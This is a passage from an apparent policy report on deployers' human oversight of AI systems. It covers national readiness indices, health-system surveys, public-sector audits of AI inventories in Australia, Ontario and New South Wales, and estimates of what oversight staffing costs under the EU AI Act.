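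The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks 195 countries using 69 indicators in six areas: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion of AI, and resilience. The United States ranks first. Belarus ranks lowest in Europe, according to Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking*.

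Most of the index has little to do with checking decisions. A country scores higher for its private AI industry and computing capacity, neither of which gives a social worker more time to review a case file. The governance area is more relevant, since it covers principles for protecting people's rights and how governments apply them in the public sector, but it assesses national arrangements rather than whether overseers catch errors.

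An overall score can also hide wide differences between areas. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt has a perfect 100 for policy capacity but 57.5 overall, which puts it 51st. A bank in Cairo might infer from the policy score that the state has plans for AI, but it would need other evidence that anyone has carried them out.

Changes in rank between editions are hard to interpret. Earlier editions assessed a government's readiness to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition uses new indicators to assess the broader question of how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. China rose from 23rd to 8th and Egypt from 65th to 51st in the 2025 edition, but some of that movement may come from the new method. Iida and colleagues also think China's position understates its abilities, because outsiders can see little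 of what its government does.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assesses countries without ranking them. Under its Readiness Assessment Methodology, national teams gather evidence on law, society, education and science, the economy and technology, which goes into a country report with recommendations. The method is based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which includes human oversight among its principles. A country report can help a deployer find gaps in national law or institutions, but a hospital cannot use it to judge its own overseers because it only assesses the country.

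### The WHO surveys of health systems

Hospitals have a source closer to their own work. WHO/Europe surveyed the 53 countries in its region, which extends into Central Asia, and 50 answered. AI was already in use in many of them, while the legal and financial arrangements were much less common:

- 32 countries (64%) use AI-assisted diagnostics, and half have AI chatbots for patients.
- Four countries (8%) have a national strategy for AI in health, and seven more are developing one.
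- 8% have liability standards for AI in health, meaning rules on who must answer for its mistakes, according to WHO/Europe.
- 26 countries (52%) have chosen priority areas for AI in health, but only a quarter of countries have allocated money to carry them out.

Governments most often named legal uncertainty as a barrier (43 countries, or 86%), followed by cost (39 countries, or 78%), according to UN News' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare*.

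These answers concern barriers to adopting AI, which can differ from barriers to overseeing it. A hospital may postpone buying a tool because nobody knows who would be liable for a mistake, so it has nothing to oversee. Another may already have the tool but lack a radiologist with time to audit it. A government that cited cost might have meant licences and computers rather than hours of review.

WHO/Europe found that 92% of countries wanted AI to reduce pressure on the workforce. But overseeing AI takes up some of the staff time that the technology is supposed to free, so a hospital that plans around the full saving will not leave its staff enough time for oversight.

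WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026) looks at the 27 EU countries separately. It uses the same survey, with answers from June 2024 to March 2025, so it does not independently confirm the regional results. A summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), also titled *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, reports that nearly half of EU countries had created dedicated professional roles for AI and data science in health, and that several planned to introduce or expand AI training.

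UNRIC presents these findings as momentum, but they also show that at least seven of the 27 countries used AI in diagnostics without the dedicated roles. About 20 countries (74%) used it, and at most 13 had the roles. Clinicians remain responsible for decisions they make with tools they may not fully understand. A data scientist could help them, but creating such a post does not by itself make anyone responsible for overseeing a system.

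Both reports rely on governments' descriptions of their own health systems, which weakens them as evidence about oversight. The percentages are also shares of countries rather than hospitals, so they do not show how much practice varies between a university hospital and a small rural one.

### Four African countries

Outside Europe, deployers may have to follow national rules and also meet demands from EU customers and suppliers. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) compared South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They analysed laws, national strategies, regulators' guidance and other public documents, then applied the same business scenarios to each country. In one scenario, a financial technology company supplies credit scores to an EU bank. In another, an African bank buys an AI system from a European vendor.

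All four countries have data protection laws, financial regulators and a national AI strategy or policy framework. Okoro and Radeljić also describe regulatory sandboxes for financial technology in South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt. They identify fragmentation as the main difficulty. A bank may assess privacy under one law, operational risk under banking rules and cybersecurity under a third framework, and still have no process for deciding whether it is a provider or a deployer under the EU AI Act.

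Getting evidence can be just as hard. A bank with good internal controls may know little about how a European vendor's model works, so its overseers cannot explain an odd result. Okoro and Radeljić suggest that such a bank record the gap and then seek better contract terms, restrict what it uses the system for, or formally accept the remaining risk. This advice is sensible for a small European council too.

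The study uses documents but no interviews, confidential contracts or internal compliance records, so it can establish which rules exist but not how bank staff apply them. Okoro and Radeljić chose the countries for contrast and do not rank them or treat them as representative of Africa. They also describe the EU's high-risk duties as applying since August 2026 and use the old wording of the AI literacy duty, although the Digital Omnibus had changed both the date and the wording in July. A deployer can use their method, but the current dates are in the amended Act.

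Their scale for an organisation's readiness runs from 0 (unaware) to 4 (assured). They score matters such as contracts, evidence and monitoring separately because an average can hide a serious weakness. National indices can hide weaknesses in the same way. Ireland and Estonia both score 0.83 on the OECD index, but Euronews (2026) reports that in 2024 Ireland scored 25% for online access to health records and Estonia scored 100%. Ireland's government did not approve the start of procurement for a national electronic health record until February 2026.

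### Does digital maturity bring better oversight?

Estonia offers the best case that a country's digital capacity helps people oversee AI. With linked records, a doctor who doubts an AI recommendation can compare it with the patient's history more easily than if that history were on paper in another town. About 91% of Estonians used their electronic identity in 2025, which should also make it easier to match patients to the right records.

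These advantages make for better conditions for oversight, but neither the Commission nor WHO/Europe reports how often Estonian overseers catch a wrong output. Estonia also has a shortage of ICT professionals, which the European Commission describes as a main obstacle to further digitalisation. A government-backed forecast put the country's need for them at 40,200 by 2027, one and a half times the 2020 number. Meanwhile the government wants AI chatbots to help with all digital public service procedures by 2030, so there will be more to oversee and perhaps too few people who understand the systems.

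The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how badly oversight can fail in a highly digitised state. Dutch parents receive the benefit in advance to help pay for childcare. Over more than a decade, the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud or demanded large repayments, sometimes of the whole sum because of a small paperwork mistake. Many families fell into severe debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A year earlier, the Netherlands had ranked fourth in the EU on the Commission's digital index, which then still gave countries an overall score.

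From 2013 the tax administration scored applications for risk using a model that learned from past cases, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they could read the file but not examine the reason for suspicion. In terms of Article 14 of the AI Act, they had no means of interpreting the output correctly.

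Good data made part of the harm possible, and a state with poorer records might have had more trouble singling people out by nationality. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its risk indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

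The model was only partly to blame for the affair. Officials had pursued parents harshly before 2013, and the administration interpreted the law to require full repayment even for minor errors. The highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. An overseer who understood the score perfectly would still have worked under those rules. The affair is therefore evidence that oversight can fail despite digital maturity, but weaker evidence about what better software could have achieved.

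Failures also occur at different levels of digital maturity. Australia, where staff approved Robodebt notices under pressure to meet targets, has the second-highest OECD score, 0.88. Poland, where some managers discouraged advisers from overriding the jobseeker algorithm, scores 0.56. Both schemes ended by 2019 and the scores describe 2023 and 2024, so Australia may have improved since, partly in response to the scandal. Still, targets and managers' fears did damage in both countries, and better registers would not have removed those pressures.

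The available evidence does not show whether digitally mature countries oversee AI better on average. To test that, researchers would need a measure of oversight quality across many countries, such as the share of known errors that overseers catch, and none of these indices contains one. It seems most plausible that usable records make good oversight easier but do little to ensure it. They help an overseer who has time, authority and a reason to doubt the output. In the Dutch case, officials had records but lacked the explanation they needed to question the score.

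### Using national scores in a deployment decision

A deployer can use a national score to decide what to check. A low score for data exchange suggests that overseers will spend longer finding records, so the organisation should check whether they do before it sets caseloads. A company with offices in Tallinn and Bucharest has reason to plan different procedures for each, even if it buys the same tool for both. EU deployers can find the details in the 27 national reports on the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) page.

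A hospital in a country with a high digital score still has to check whether its own records are complete, whether a radiologist can open them during a shift, and whether a manager will support a decision to reject an output. The score also doesn't help an organisation show that it has met Article 26. The Netherlands came eighth in the EU for digital public services in 2026, but the European Commission reports that Dutch government organisations still run separate systems and data infrastructures. A Dutch council has to find out which of those systems its overseers can reach.

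Where national support is missing, the deployer can sometimes replace it, and otherwise it should use the AI system for less:

| Missing from the country | What the deployer can do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Digital records | Limit the system to cases with a usable record; allow time for paper files | Overseers approve cases before the file arrives |
| Connected registers | Agree direct access with the other office; ask the person for documents | Staff check an output only against the data that produced it |
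| A working regulator | Ask the data protection authority or sector regulator; keep a record of the question | Nobody can name the office that would take a report |
| Guidance in the local language | Translate the provider's oversight instructions and have overseers try them | Only the legal department has read the instructions |
| Public training | Share courses with similar organisations or a trade association | Staff have general AI certificates but cannot describe how their own tool fails |
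| A sandbox | Run a limited trial with a partner and no automatic decisions | Managers treat another organisation's trial as proof for their own |

Small organisations cannot afford some of these substitutes. Okoro and Radeljić recommend that business associations develop common questionnaires, model contract terms and training, which would spread the cost. But business associations cannot supply a missing population register. If overseers have no independent record to check an output against, and the affected person cannot easily provide one, the deployer should not use the system for decisions that depend on that information.

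The people approving the purchase should ask to see a few real cases in which an overseer found the record needed to challenge an output, and how long that took. The business case should not cite the country's ranking as evidence that oversight will work.

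## Listing the AI systems in use and checking their records

Oversight starts with an AI inventory, which lists each AI system an organisation uses, with its purpose, owner and risk level. Article 26 of the AI Act applies to each high-risk system separately, so a hospital that has overlooked one cannot assign an overseer to it, keep its logs or report its failures. National scores do not show what software a particular hospital runs, so someone has to find the systems, name an owner for each and set its risk level. They then have to check that an overseer could get the records needed to question an output.

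### Finding the systems

Purchasing records are a sensible place to start, but they miss AI built into other software. A supplier may add a scoring or summarising feature to a program the organisation has used for years, with no new contract. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) describes such features as one reason government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, are adopting more AI.

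The auditors examined ten agencies that already use AI heavily or could benefit most from it. All ten keep an AI register. Six registers cover all AI use, while four cover only the systems that the agency has assessed under the state's AI framework. Those four therefore omit unassessed systems, which may need more attention than the others. Only one of the ten agencies had considered the particular risks of AI in its procurement. Most did not track AI costs centrally, so their finance departments could not easily use bills to identify the systems in use.

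A deployer can write to each of its software suppliers and ask which features use AI, whether they are on by default and how to switch them off. It should also ask contractors similar questions, since they may use AI on its behalf.

An organisation also needs to ask its own departments what AI they use, but their answers can be wrong. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that the Australian Taxation Office had no central inventory of its AI. In September 2024 the tax office had told the auditors about 43 models it had built, eight public generative AI tools it had approved, and a few other uses such as the assistant on its website, and said there was nothing else. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. It had retired the original models, but in January 2025 it told the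 auditors that it was using commercial software with AI to analyse large volumes of data. The tax office probably left these uses out because nobody had a complete list to consult.

Whole governments have the same difficulty. For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit institutions, twelve institutions led by Israel's compared how ready their governments were for AI. Five of the ten governments with an answer on this point had not surveyed which parts of the public sector use AI.

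### Tools that staff use without approval

Free AI websites leave no invoice or contract, so an organisation has to find them through its network or its staff. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) uses network data to report that 12,000 staff in the Canadian province's public service visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft's security tool Defender gave 244 of these sites, about 60%, a score of five or lower out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe. The score reflects the risk of exposing data. The percentage counts sites rather than visits, so it does not measure how much of the staff's AI use was unsafe.

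Ontario's government had approved one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which accounted for about 6% of staff use of such sites. Other popular sites accounted for the remaining 94%, so providing an approved tool had not been enough to draw staff away from them. The government could see which sites staff visited, but had no controls to detect whether they uploaded health card numbers or contracts. It says that it has since blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 users a month, but the auditors have not verified either statement.

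A single unapproved tool can do harm. In September 2024, an AI transcription tool recorded a meeting where staff at an Ontario hospital discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A former employee had used the tool at the hospital, and the province did not yet have a list of approved products.

Surveys suggest that unsanctioned use of AI tools at work is common, but their estimates differ. Thomson Reuters reports that 34% of professionals, and about 27% of those in government, admitted in its 2026 survey to using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports 49%, from a survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and the United States run by BlackFog, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

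Organisations find far fewer cases when they wait for staff to report themselves. By December 2024 the Australian Taxation Office knew of six breaches of its generative AI policy, all reported by the person responsible, while more than 2,000 of its staff were using approved tools. Six is so far below the survey rates that the office had probably missed most breaches. Network data do not depend on staff being honest, but they miss what people do on their own phones. An organisation needs both network data and self-reports, and it will probably learn more if it gives staff a limited period in which to declare tools without punishment.

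### Naming an owner and setting the risk level

Each system needs a named owner who keeps its entry accurate after approval and remains responsible for changes, while the overseer watches the outputs. In a small council one person may do both jobs, but an owner who argued for buying a system may be reluctant to report that it works badly.

In Ontario, one committee endorses AI projects and another approves them, but the province's Auditor General found that the responsible ministry had set no roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects afterwards. Under such an arrangement, a system could gain new users or a new purpose without anyone being responsible for updating its entry. All ten New South Wales agencies had addressed accountability for AI, so they had considered who should be responsible, but this does not show that the owners were doing the work.

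A system's risk level depends on how it affects people, including before anyone reviews its output. The Australian Taxation Office's list of 43 models gave their names, groupings and running times, but not their purpose, their data or how far they acted automatically. When the auditors asked, the tax office said that 13 of the models included automated actions and seven selected cases for compliance action. It says that a person always makes the decisions that affect taxpayers. But a taxpayer whom a model selects for an audit already has to find receipts and answer letters, so the model's entry in the list should record that selection as an effect.

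The best-known finding from this audit by the Australian National Audit Office is that 32 of the tax office's 43 models in production, or 74%, lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which checks for problems such as unfair bias and breaches of privacy. However, the tax office required the assessment only for models that were new or significantly changed since January 2022. By the tax office's count, 24 models needed one, and 14 of them, or 58%, lacked it. These were 12 of the 22 new models and both of the older models that had changed significantly. The true share may be higher, because the auditors thought the tax office's definition of a significant change was narrower than its own guidance.

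The tax office's data ethics team kept a register of the assessments that staff had started or finished, but did not check that every model requiring an assessment had one. Staff cannot find missing assessments from such a register unless they compare it with a full list of models. In December 2024, the tax office completed the data ethics assessment for a group of models that assess work-related expense claims, more than three years after the first of these models went into use. The team was also piloting a separate ethics assessment designed for models. It asked the data scientists for updates on this second assessment in December 2023 and February 2024 but got no reply. The tax office expected to complete it in early 2025.

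Older systems are also easy to miss because they may predate the assessment framework. In New South Wales, 2 of 15 AI projects had not been assessed under the state's framework for this reason, although current guidance expects agencies to apply it throughout a system's life. Records need to include a dated explanation for any later change in a system's risk level. Outsiders had no such explanation for the systems that US agencies relabelled.

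An entry for the CT tool that flags possible haemorrhages might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Head CT tool, version 3.2 |
| Purpose | Flags suspect scans so that radiologists read them sooner |
| Provider | Company name, contact for faults, contract end date |
| Owner | Head of radiology, by name |
| Overseers | Senior radiologist and clinical safety officer, by name |
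| Risk level | High-risk as a medical device; duties start 2 August 2028 |
| Actions without a person | Reorders the reading list; sends no reports |
| Logs | Scan number, score, version, radiologist's response; kept 24 months |
| How to stop it | Switch in the imaging system; any on-call radiologist may use it |
| Provider's evidence | Test report, with the scanners and patients it covers |
| Last check | Date and name |

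### Whether an overseer can see the case

Once a system is listed, someone should try to check one of its real outputs with an overseer. The overseer needs the scan, application or photograph that the system processed, and usually an independent record too.

In New South Wales, AI picks out camera photographs that may show a seatbelt offence, and at least three people review each one before the state issues a fine. Transport for NSW, the agency in charge, crops the images and may blur faces to protect privacy. This is an easy case because the reviewers can still do their job: any offence is visible in the part of the picture they see.

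Most decisions depend on more than one record. A benefits officer may need an employer's record, an earlier claim and a letter scanned ten years ago, all in different systems. If the old system cannot exchange data with the new one, the officer has to request the file and either wait for it or approve the output without it. EUROSAI reports that five of eight governments named technical gaps, including fragmented old systems and incompatible technology, as a barrier to sharing data between ministries. Six named legal and governance constraints, so new software alone would not give every overseer access.

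Some old systems can no longer receive security updates, and agencies in New South Wales protect them by isolating them or restricting who can log in. This is sensible, but it can also prevent an overseer from checking a system's records. The owner should therefore ask the IT department to keep the overseer's access when it isolates a system.

### Whether the logs show what the system displayed

An overseer who reviews a complaint in June about a decision made in February needs to know what the screen showed at the time. The log should record the input data, the output, the time, the software version and what the person did in response. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 26 may be too short if people can appeal later than that.

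Old software often prevents this check without anyone noticing. It may overwrite the earlier score each night, or it may give a person a different case number from the one in the AI system, so that nobody can match the two records. The deployer can look for these problems by trying to reconstruct a case from several months ago.

The Australian Taxation Office keeps past versions of its models' code, but it can reproduce an old result only if the data from that time still exist. It told the auditors that results can also be harder to reproduce once the systems used to develop or run a model have been retired. For some of the models that assess work-related expenses, it had not recorded why it weighted certain criteria as it did. It might therefore be unable to explain a calculation to the taxpayer even if it could repeat it.

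Organisations also have a good reason not to keep everything. The tax office noted that deleting data it no longer needs can conflict with being able to reproduce results. Transport for NSW promptly and permanently deletes photographs that show no offence, which protects millions of innocent drivers but means reviewers cannot go back and see what the AI missed. Keeping a small sample for a short time under strict access rules might be a reasonable compromise where the law allows it.

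### Whether an override works

Rejecting an output achieves little if another system has already acted on it. For example, an AI tool might mark a benefit claim as suspect, and an old payment system might collect these marks every night and freeze the payments. An officer can clear the mark in the morning, but the payment stays frozen until someone corrects the payment system by hand. The only reliable way to check that corrections take effect is to follow one through to the payment or letter it should change.

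The Australian Taxation Office's process allows for a check, after a model goes into use, that its outputs appear properly in the systems that receive them. The Australian National Audit Office examined 14 models in detail and found no evidence of this check for any of them. The models may have worked well, but the tax office had no record showing that they did.

Sometimes staff can override an AI system, but no record is kept when they do. In Ontario, doctors can use AI scribes, which turn a conversation with a patient into medical notes. Guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the province did not require the software to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, has agreed to look into making confirmation mandatory. This would help an investigator, though it would not prove that the doctor had actually reviewed the notes. The record would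 be more informative if it also included the AI's draft alongside the final note.

### What the provider's evidence covers

Supply Ontario approved 20 companies to sell AI scribes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, 11 of them had filed no outside security audit or certification, and five had filed no assessments of threats and privacy risks. All 20 declared that they had the necessary documents, and the rules let bidders give a date for supplying them later. Supply Ontario therefore approved the 11 companies without reading an outside audit, although some of them may have had one.

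Those certificates concern security and privacy, so even a complete set would not tell a doctor whether the notes are accurate. On that question the agency had evidence of its own. It gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. They found errors in the notes of all 20 approved companies:

- Nine systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
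- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Two recordings are too few to show how often these products make mistakes in a real surgery. The bidders also produced the notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result, but the notes still contained errors.

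Such products were able to pass because of how bids were scored. Accuracy counted for 4% of the points and a presence in Ontario for 30%. Bidders needed 371 of 530 points, and could reach 407 with none for accuracy, security or bias controls. Supply Ontario refused to increase those weights because it considers them adequate when combined with its mandatory requirements. That defence is not very strong, because bidders met the first-stage requirements by attesting to their own compliance. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, and its current contracts require a security audit report every year.

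Evidence on file can also be too weak to rely on. Ontario bought a service that checks people's identity online by matching their faces. The supplier's 2022 test covered 214 people, too few according to its own report. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fakes covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report, although it says it has since planned a phased launch with more diverse testing and an in-person alternative.

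If a supplier tested its CT tool on images from recent scanners, the results may not hold for a rural hospital with a much older scanner. The overseer should ask which equipment, software versions and groups of people the tests covered, and write any gap into the inventory.

### What audits show and where they stop

Auditors can demand documents and compare them with what an organisation says about itself. The Australian Taxation Office told the parliamentary committee about its document analysis, and the auditors compared that disclosure with what the office had told them a month earlier. A one-off questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer. The tax office audit cost about A$893,000, however, and an ordinary council will be able to afford only a few of the same checks.

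The EUROSAI comparison is weaker evidence than the other three. Its joint findings are based on answers to more than 92 set questions about national readiness, and some draw on only five or six responses. The comparison helps identify problems that recur across countries but provides little information about any particular office.

All four audits focus on governance, purchasing and paperwork, and none measures how often overseers catch a wrong output. The medical professionals in Ontario were asked to look for errors and found them, which does not show that a busy doctor would. For the seatbelt cameras, the Audit Office of NSW describes the three reviewers but does not say how many of the AI's selections they reject.

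The Australian Taxation Office reported that 97.86% of the closed cases selected by one of its expense models ended with a change to at least one claim. This could mean that the model is very accurate, or that reviewers tend to find something once a model has flagged a case. The auditors' methods did not include deciding a sample of cases again. The Australian National Audit Office says it will keep concentrating on governance while it builds the skills to test AI tools in practice. Testing a tool would still not show whether the people who oversee it notice its mistakes.

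Good paperwork is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. Bad paperwork is more informative, since an overseer cannot use a log that nobody kept.

### A full list or the most important systems first

A complete inventory takes time that a small organisation may not have. If Ontario filled in a detailed entry for each of the 400 websites its staff visited, overseers would have less time for cases. Large organisations can be slow too: the Australian Taxation Office was building a register of its models in July 2024 and expected to finish it in March 2025, with full performance monitoring to follow in December 2026.

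But an organisation has to find its AI systems before it can rank them. The transcription tool at the Ontario hospital would have looked like a minor office aid until it sent out patients' information. The four New South Wales registers that cover only assessed systems can leave out tools like this, because the organisation decides which systems matter before it has looked at them all.

Most deployers would do better to make a short entry for every system, giving its name, its owner and whether it affects decisions about people, and to complete a full entry only for those that do. They should start work on the systems they already know matter before the search is finished. For example, an employer that knows it uses a CV-sifting tool can check the tool's logs this week. However, short entries tend to stay short, so each one needs a review date. A dental practice with five programs can complete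 full entries for all of them.

### Signs of a failing inventory

Managers can look for most of these signs without technical help:

- The owner of a system is a department, or a person who has left.
- The list contains only systems that passed an assessment, or only those that the IT department bought.
- Staff have declared no unapproved tools, but the network records show regular visits to AI websites.
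- The organisation gives an outsider one account of its AI and has to correct it a month later.
- Nobody has added or removed a system for a year, although suppliers have updated their software several times.
- Entries say that test evidence is "available from the supplier", and nobody has asked for it.
- An overseer whom the list names does not know about the role, or cannot open last month's log.

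## Costing oversight and finding the money

Once a deployer has listed its AI systems, it has to work out how many hours their overseers need and who will pay for those hours. Health ministries often cite cost as a barrier to AI. If a hospital budgets only for the software licence, it will have nobody free to oversee the system.

Part of the cost of oversight grows with the number of cases, because overseers spend time on each output they review. The rest stays roughly the same whether the system handles a thousand cases or a hundred thousand. This fixed part includes local evaluation (testing the system on the deployer's own data and cases), training overseers, keeping searchable logs, and governance (the hours managers and lawyers spend approving and checking the system).

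The division is approximate, since a larger team of overseers costs more to train. But local evaluation costs a small organisation almost as much as a large one. To measure a CT tool's error rate with the same precision, a small hospital needs about as many test scans as a large one and will take longer to collect them.

### How many staff a caseload needs

A deployer can estimate the staff it needs for review with this formula:

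Staff needed = cases per year × share reviewed × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ productive hours per employee

The result is in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is the yearly working time of one full-time employee. Productive hours are the hours left after holidays, sickness, training and meetings.

Suppose a benefits office makes 60,000 decisions a year with an AI system, a proper review takes 12 minutes, and each employee has 1,500 productive hours a year. Suppose also that an hour of labour costs €40, the approximate figure for information services in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on the Digital Omnibus. A senior specialist would cost more.

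| Choice | Hours a year | Full-time staff | Cost | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decision for 12 minutes | 12,000 | 8 | €480,000 | Much of the staff time it hoped to save |
| Review only the 15% that the system flags as doubtful, for 12 minutes | 1,800 | 1.2 | €72,000 | Any view of the other 51,000 decisions |
| Review every decision for 3 minutes | 3,000 | 2 | €120,000 | Time to open a second record |

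Under the cheapest choice, overseers see only the cases the system flags, so they miss any wrong answer it gives with a high confidence score. The three-minute review looks thorough because every file carries an overseer's name, but an officer who needs several minutes to find an employer's record will not look for it. The office has to test how many errors such quick reviews catch.

A small random sample makes the second choice much safer for little money. Reviewing 2% of the unflagged decisions as well would add 1,020 cases and 204 hours, or about €8,200 a year. If 1% of the unflagged decisions are wrong, affecting 510 people, the sample would contain about ten of them, enough to warn the office that the flags miss errors. The other 500 would still have the wrong decision unless the office then looked for them or they appealed.

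The result is only as accurate as the estimate of minutes per case. Each extra minute per case adds 1,000 hours a year if the office reviews everything. If half the files are in an old system and take 24 minutes each to review, the average rises to 18 minutes and the office needs 12 staff instead of 8. The office should time real reviews, including difficult ones, and use the mean rather than the typical case. A provider's demonstration is a poor guide to review times because someone has usually chosen the cases.

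The formula also gives a yearly average, but cases often arrive in bursts. If a quarter of the year's claims came in one month, reviewing them all that month would take 3,000 hours, or 24 people with 125 productive hours each. The office can let cases wait, bring in trained staff from elsewhere or switch the system off for some cases. If it plans for none of these, overseers will probably review each case faster. The figure of 1.2 full-time equivalents also means at least two trained people, because one person takes holidays.

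### Why small deployers pay more per case

Suppose the fixed part costs €30,000 a year, again as an illustration. That is €0.50 per decision for an organisation that makes 60,000 decisions a year, but €30 per decision for a small council that makes 1,000 with the same system.

Spending 12 minutes on each of the small council's 1,000 decisions takes 200 hours and costs €8,000, so fixed costs make up almost four-fifths of its €38,000 total. In the large office, review accounts for €480,000 of the €510,000 total. The large office can therefore save a lot by choosing carefully which cases to review, while the council saves very little that way and needs someone to share its fixed costs.

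Sampling also works badly with few cases. If the council reviewed a random 2% of its decisions, it would look at 20. If 1% of all its decisions were wrong, there would be about an 82% chance that the sample contained no errors, and the council might conclude that the system made none. It would do better to review every decision.

### What the official estimates cover

The European Union's own cost estimates mostly concern providers. The exception is in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act. The Commission estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost the deployer, which the proposal called the "user", €5,000 to €8,000 a year, equivalent to about a tenth of a full-time employee.

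A tenth of an employee's 1,500 productive hours is 150 hours, enough for 750 reviews of 12 minutes or for nine seconds on each of 60,000 decisions. The estimate may suit a specialised system that produces a few hundred outputs a year, but it does not grow with the caseload. It includes nothing separate for training or local evaluation, and almost no cost for the deployer's record-keeping, because the provider builds the logs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on a draft of the assessment as a whole, not on this figure specifically.

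The best-known total leaves out even this modest amount. The Commission estimated that high-risk rules would cost at most €100 million to €500 million a year by 2025. That range covers only providers' costs and excludes human oversight because the deployer pays for it. Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission excluded some categories of cost that its own support study had counted, so the Commission's estimate and the study are best treated as separate sources.

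The support study put the yearly compliance cost of an average AI product at about €30,000, or 17% of the investment in it, according to a summary by the legal research service DataGuidance. Oversight accounts for €7,764 of that, roughly a quarter, and the provider pays most of the rest. The study's €30,000 estimate is unrelated to the €30,000 in the example above.

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) estimates that outside certification costs a provider €23,000 for one system, or €16,800 if the product already goes through a similar check. For human oversight, the higher figure includes 30 hours to document the design and six for the outside body to review and test it. These hours cover checking whether a person could oversee the system, but not the oversight itself. The study values the provider's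 own labour at €32 an hour. Most experts at a workshop on the estimates considered this too low for AI specialists, and it would also be too low for many radiologists overseeing an AI system.

Much larger figures appeared in a 2021 lobbying dispute over a claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that had produced the underlying numbers, replied that a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Only providers of high-risk systems need one, and many already have one. A hospital that only uses a CT tool can ignore these figures unless it puts its own name on the tool, which makes it a provider.

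#### The 2025 savings estimate

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The staff document's table has lines for the postponement, AI literacy, registration, documentation by mid-sized firms and supervision by authorities, but none for deployers' review of outputs. The saving from the postponement, €68 million to €204 million, is calculated from the 2021 total for providers, so it also leaves out deployers' oversight.

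AI literacy is the largest single item in the estimated savings, at €222.75 million. The European Commission assumed that the AI literacy duty cost each of 222,750 companies that use AI an average of €1,000, on top of training they would provide anyway, and that the Omnibus would remove the duty. But the final law kept a weaker version, so between half and three quarters of the estimated savings depended on a change that lawmakers only partly made. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as overly simplistic and one-sided, and the criticism seems fair for this item.

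A deployer also should not subtract the literacy saving from its oversight budget, because it will still have to train the people who oversee its high-risk systems.

#### The figure in the press

Articles in 2026 quote a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, an article for Auton AI News, attributes the figure to the Commission but names no document. The range appears in neither the Commission's 2021 cost table nor its 2025 savings table. Mills applies it to systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules, which suggests that it describes providers' costs. Until its source and assumptions are identified, the range is not a reliable estimate of the cost of overseeing a system.

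### Whether richer hospitals test more

Surveys of US hospitals offer some evidence on whether money affects local evaluation, which is part of the fixed cost of oversight. The surveys cover predictive AI, such as software that scores a patient's risk of returning to hospital after discharge. Using data from 2023, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to carry out these evaluations.

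Figures for 2024 look much better: 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. However, they count every hospital that tested any of its models, even if it tested only a few. The American Hospital Association's survey, which supplied the data, also allows a stricter count:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
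| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The strict figures for 2023 are close to those of Nong and colleagues, so the apparent jump from 61% to 82% comes mostly from a change in what was counted. Counted the same way, the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models still rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. But in 2024 more than four in ten hospitals did not report testing most of their models for bias. After models went into use, 79% of hospitals monitored at least some of them, and 58% monitored most or all.

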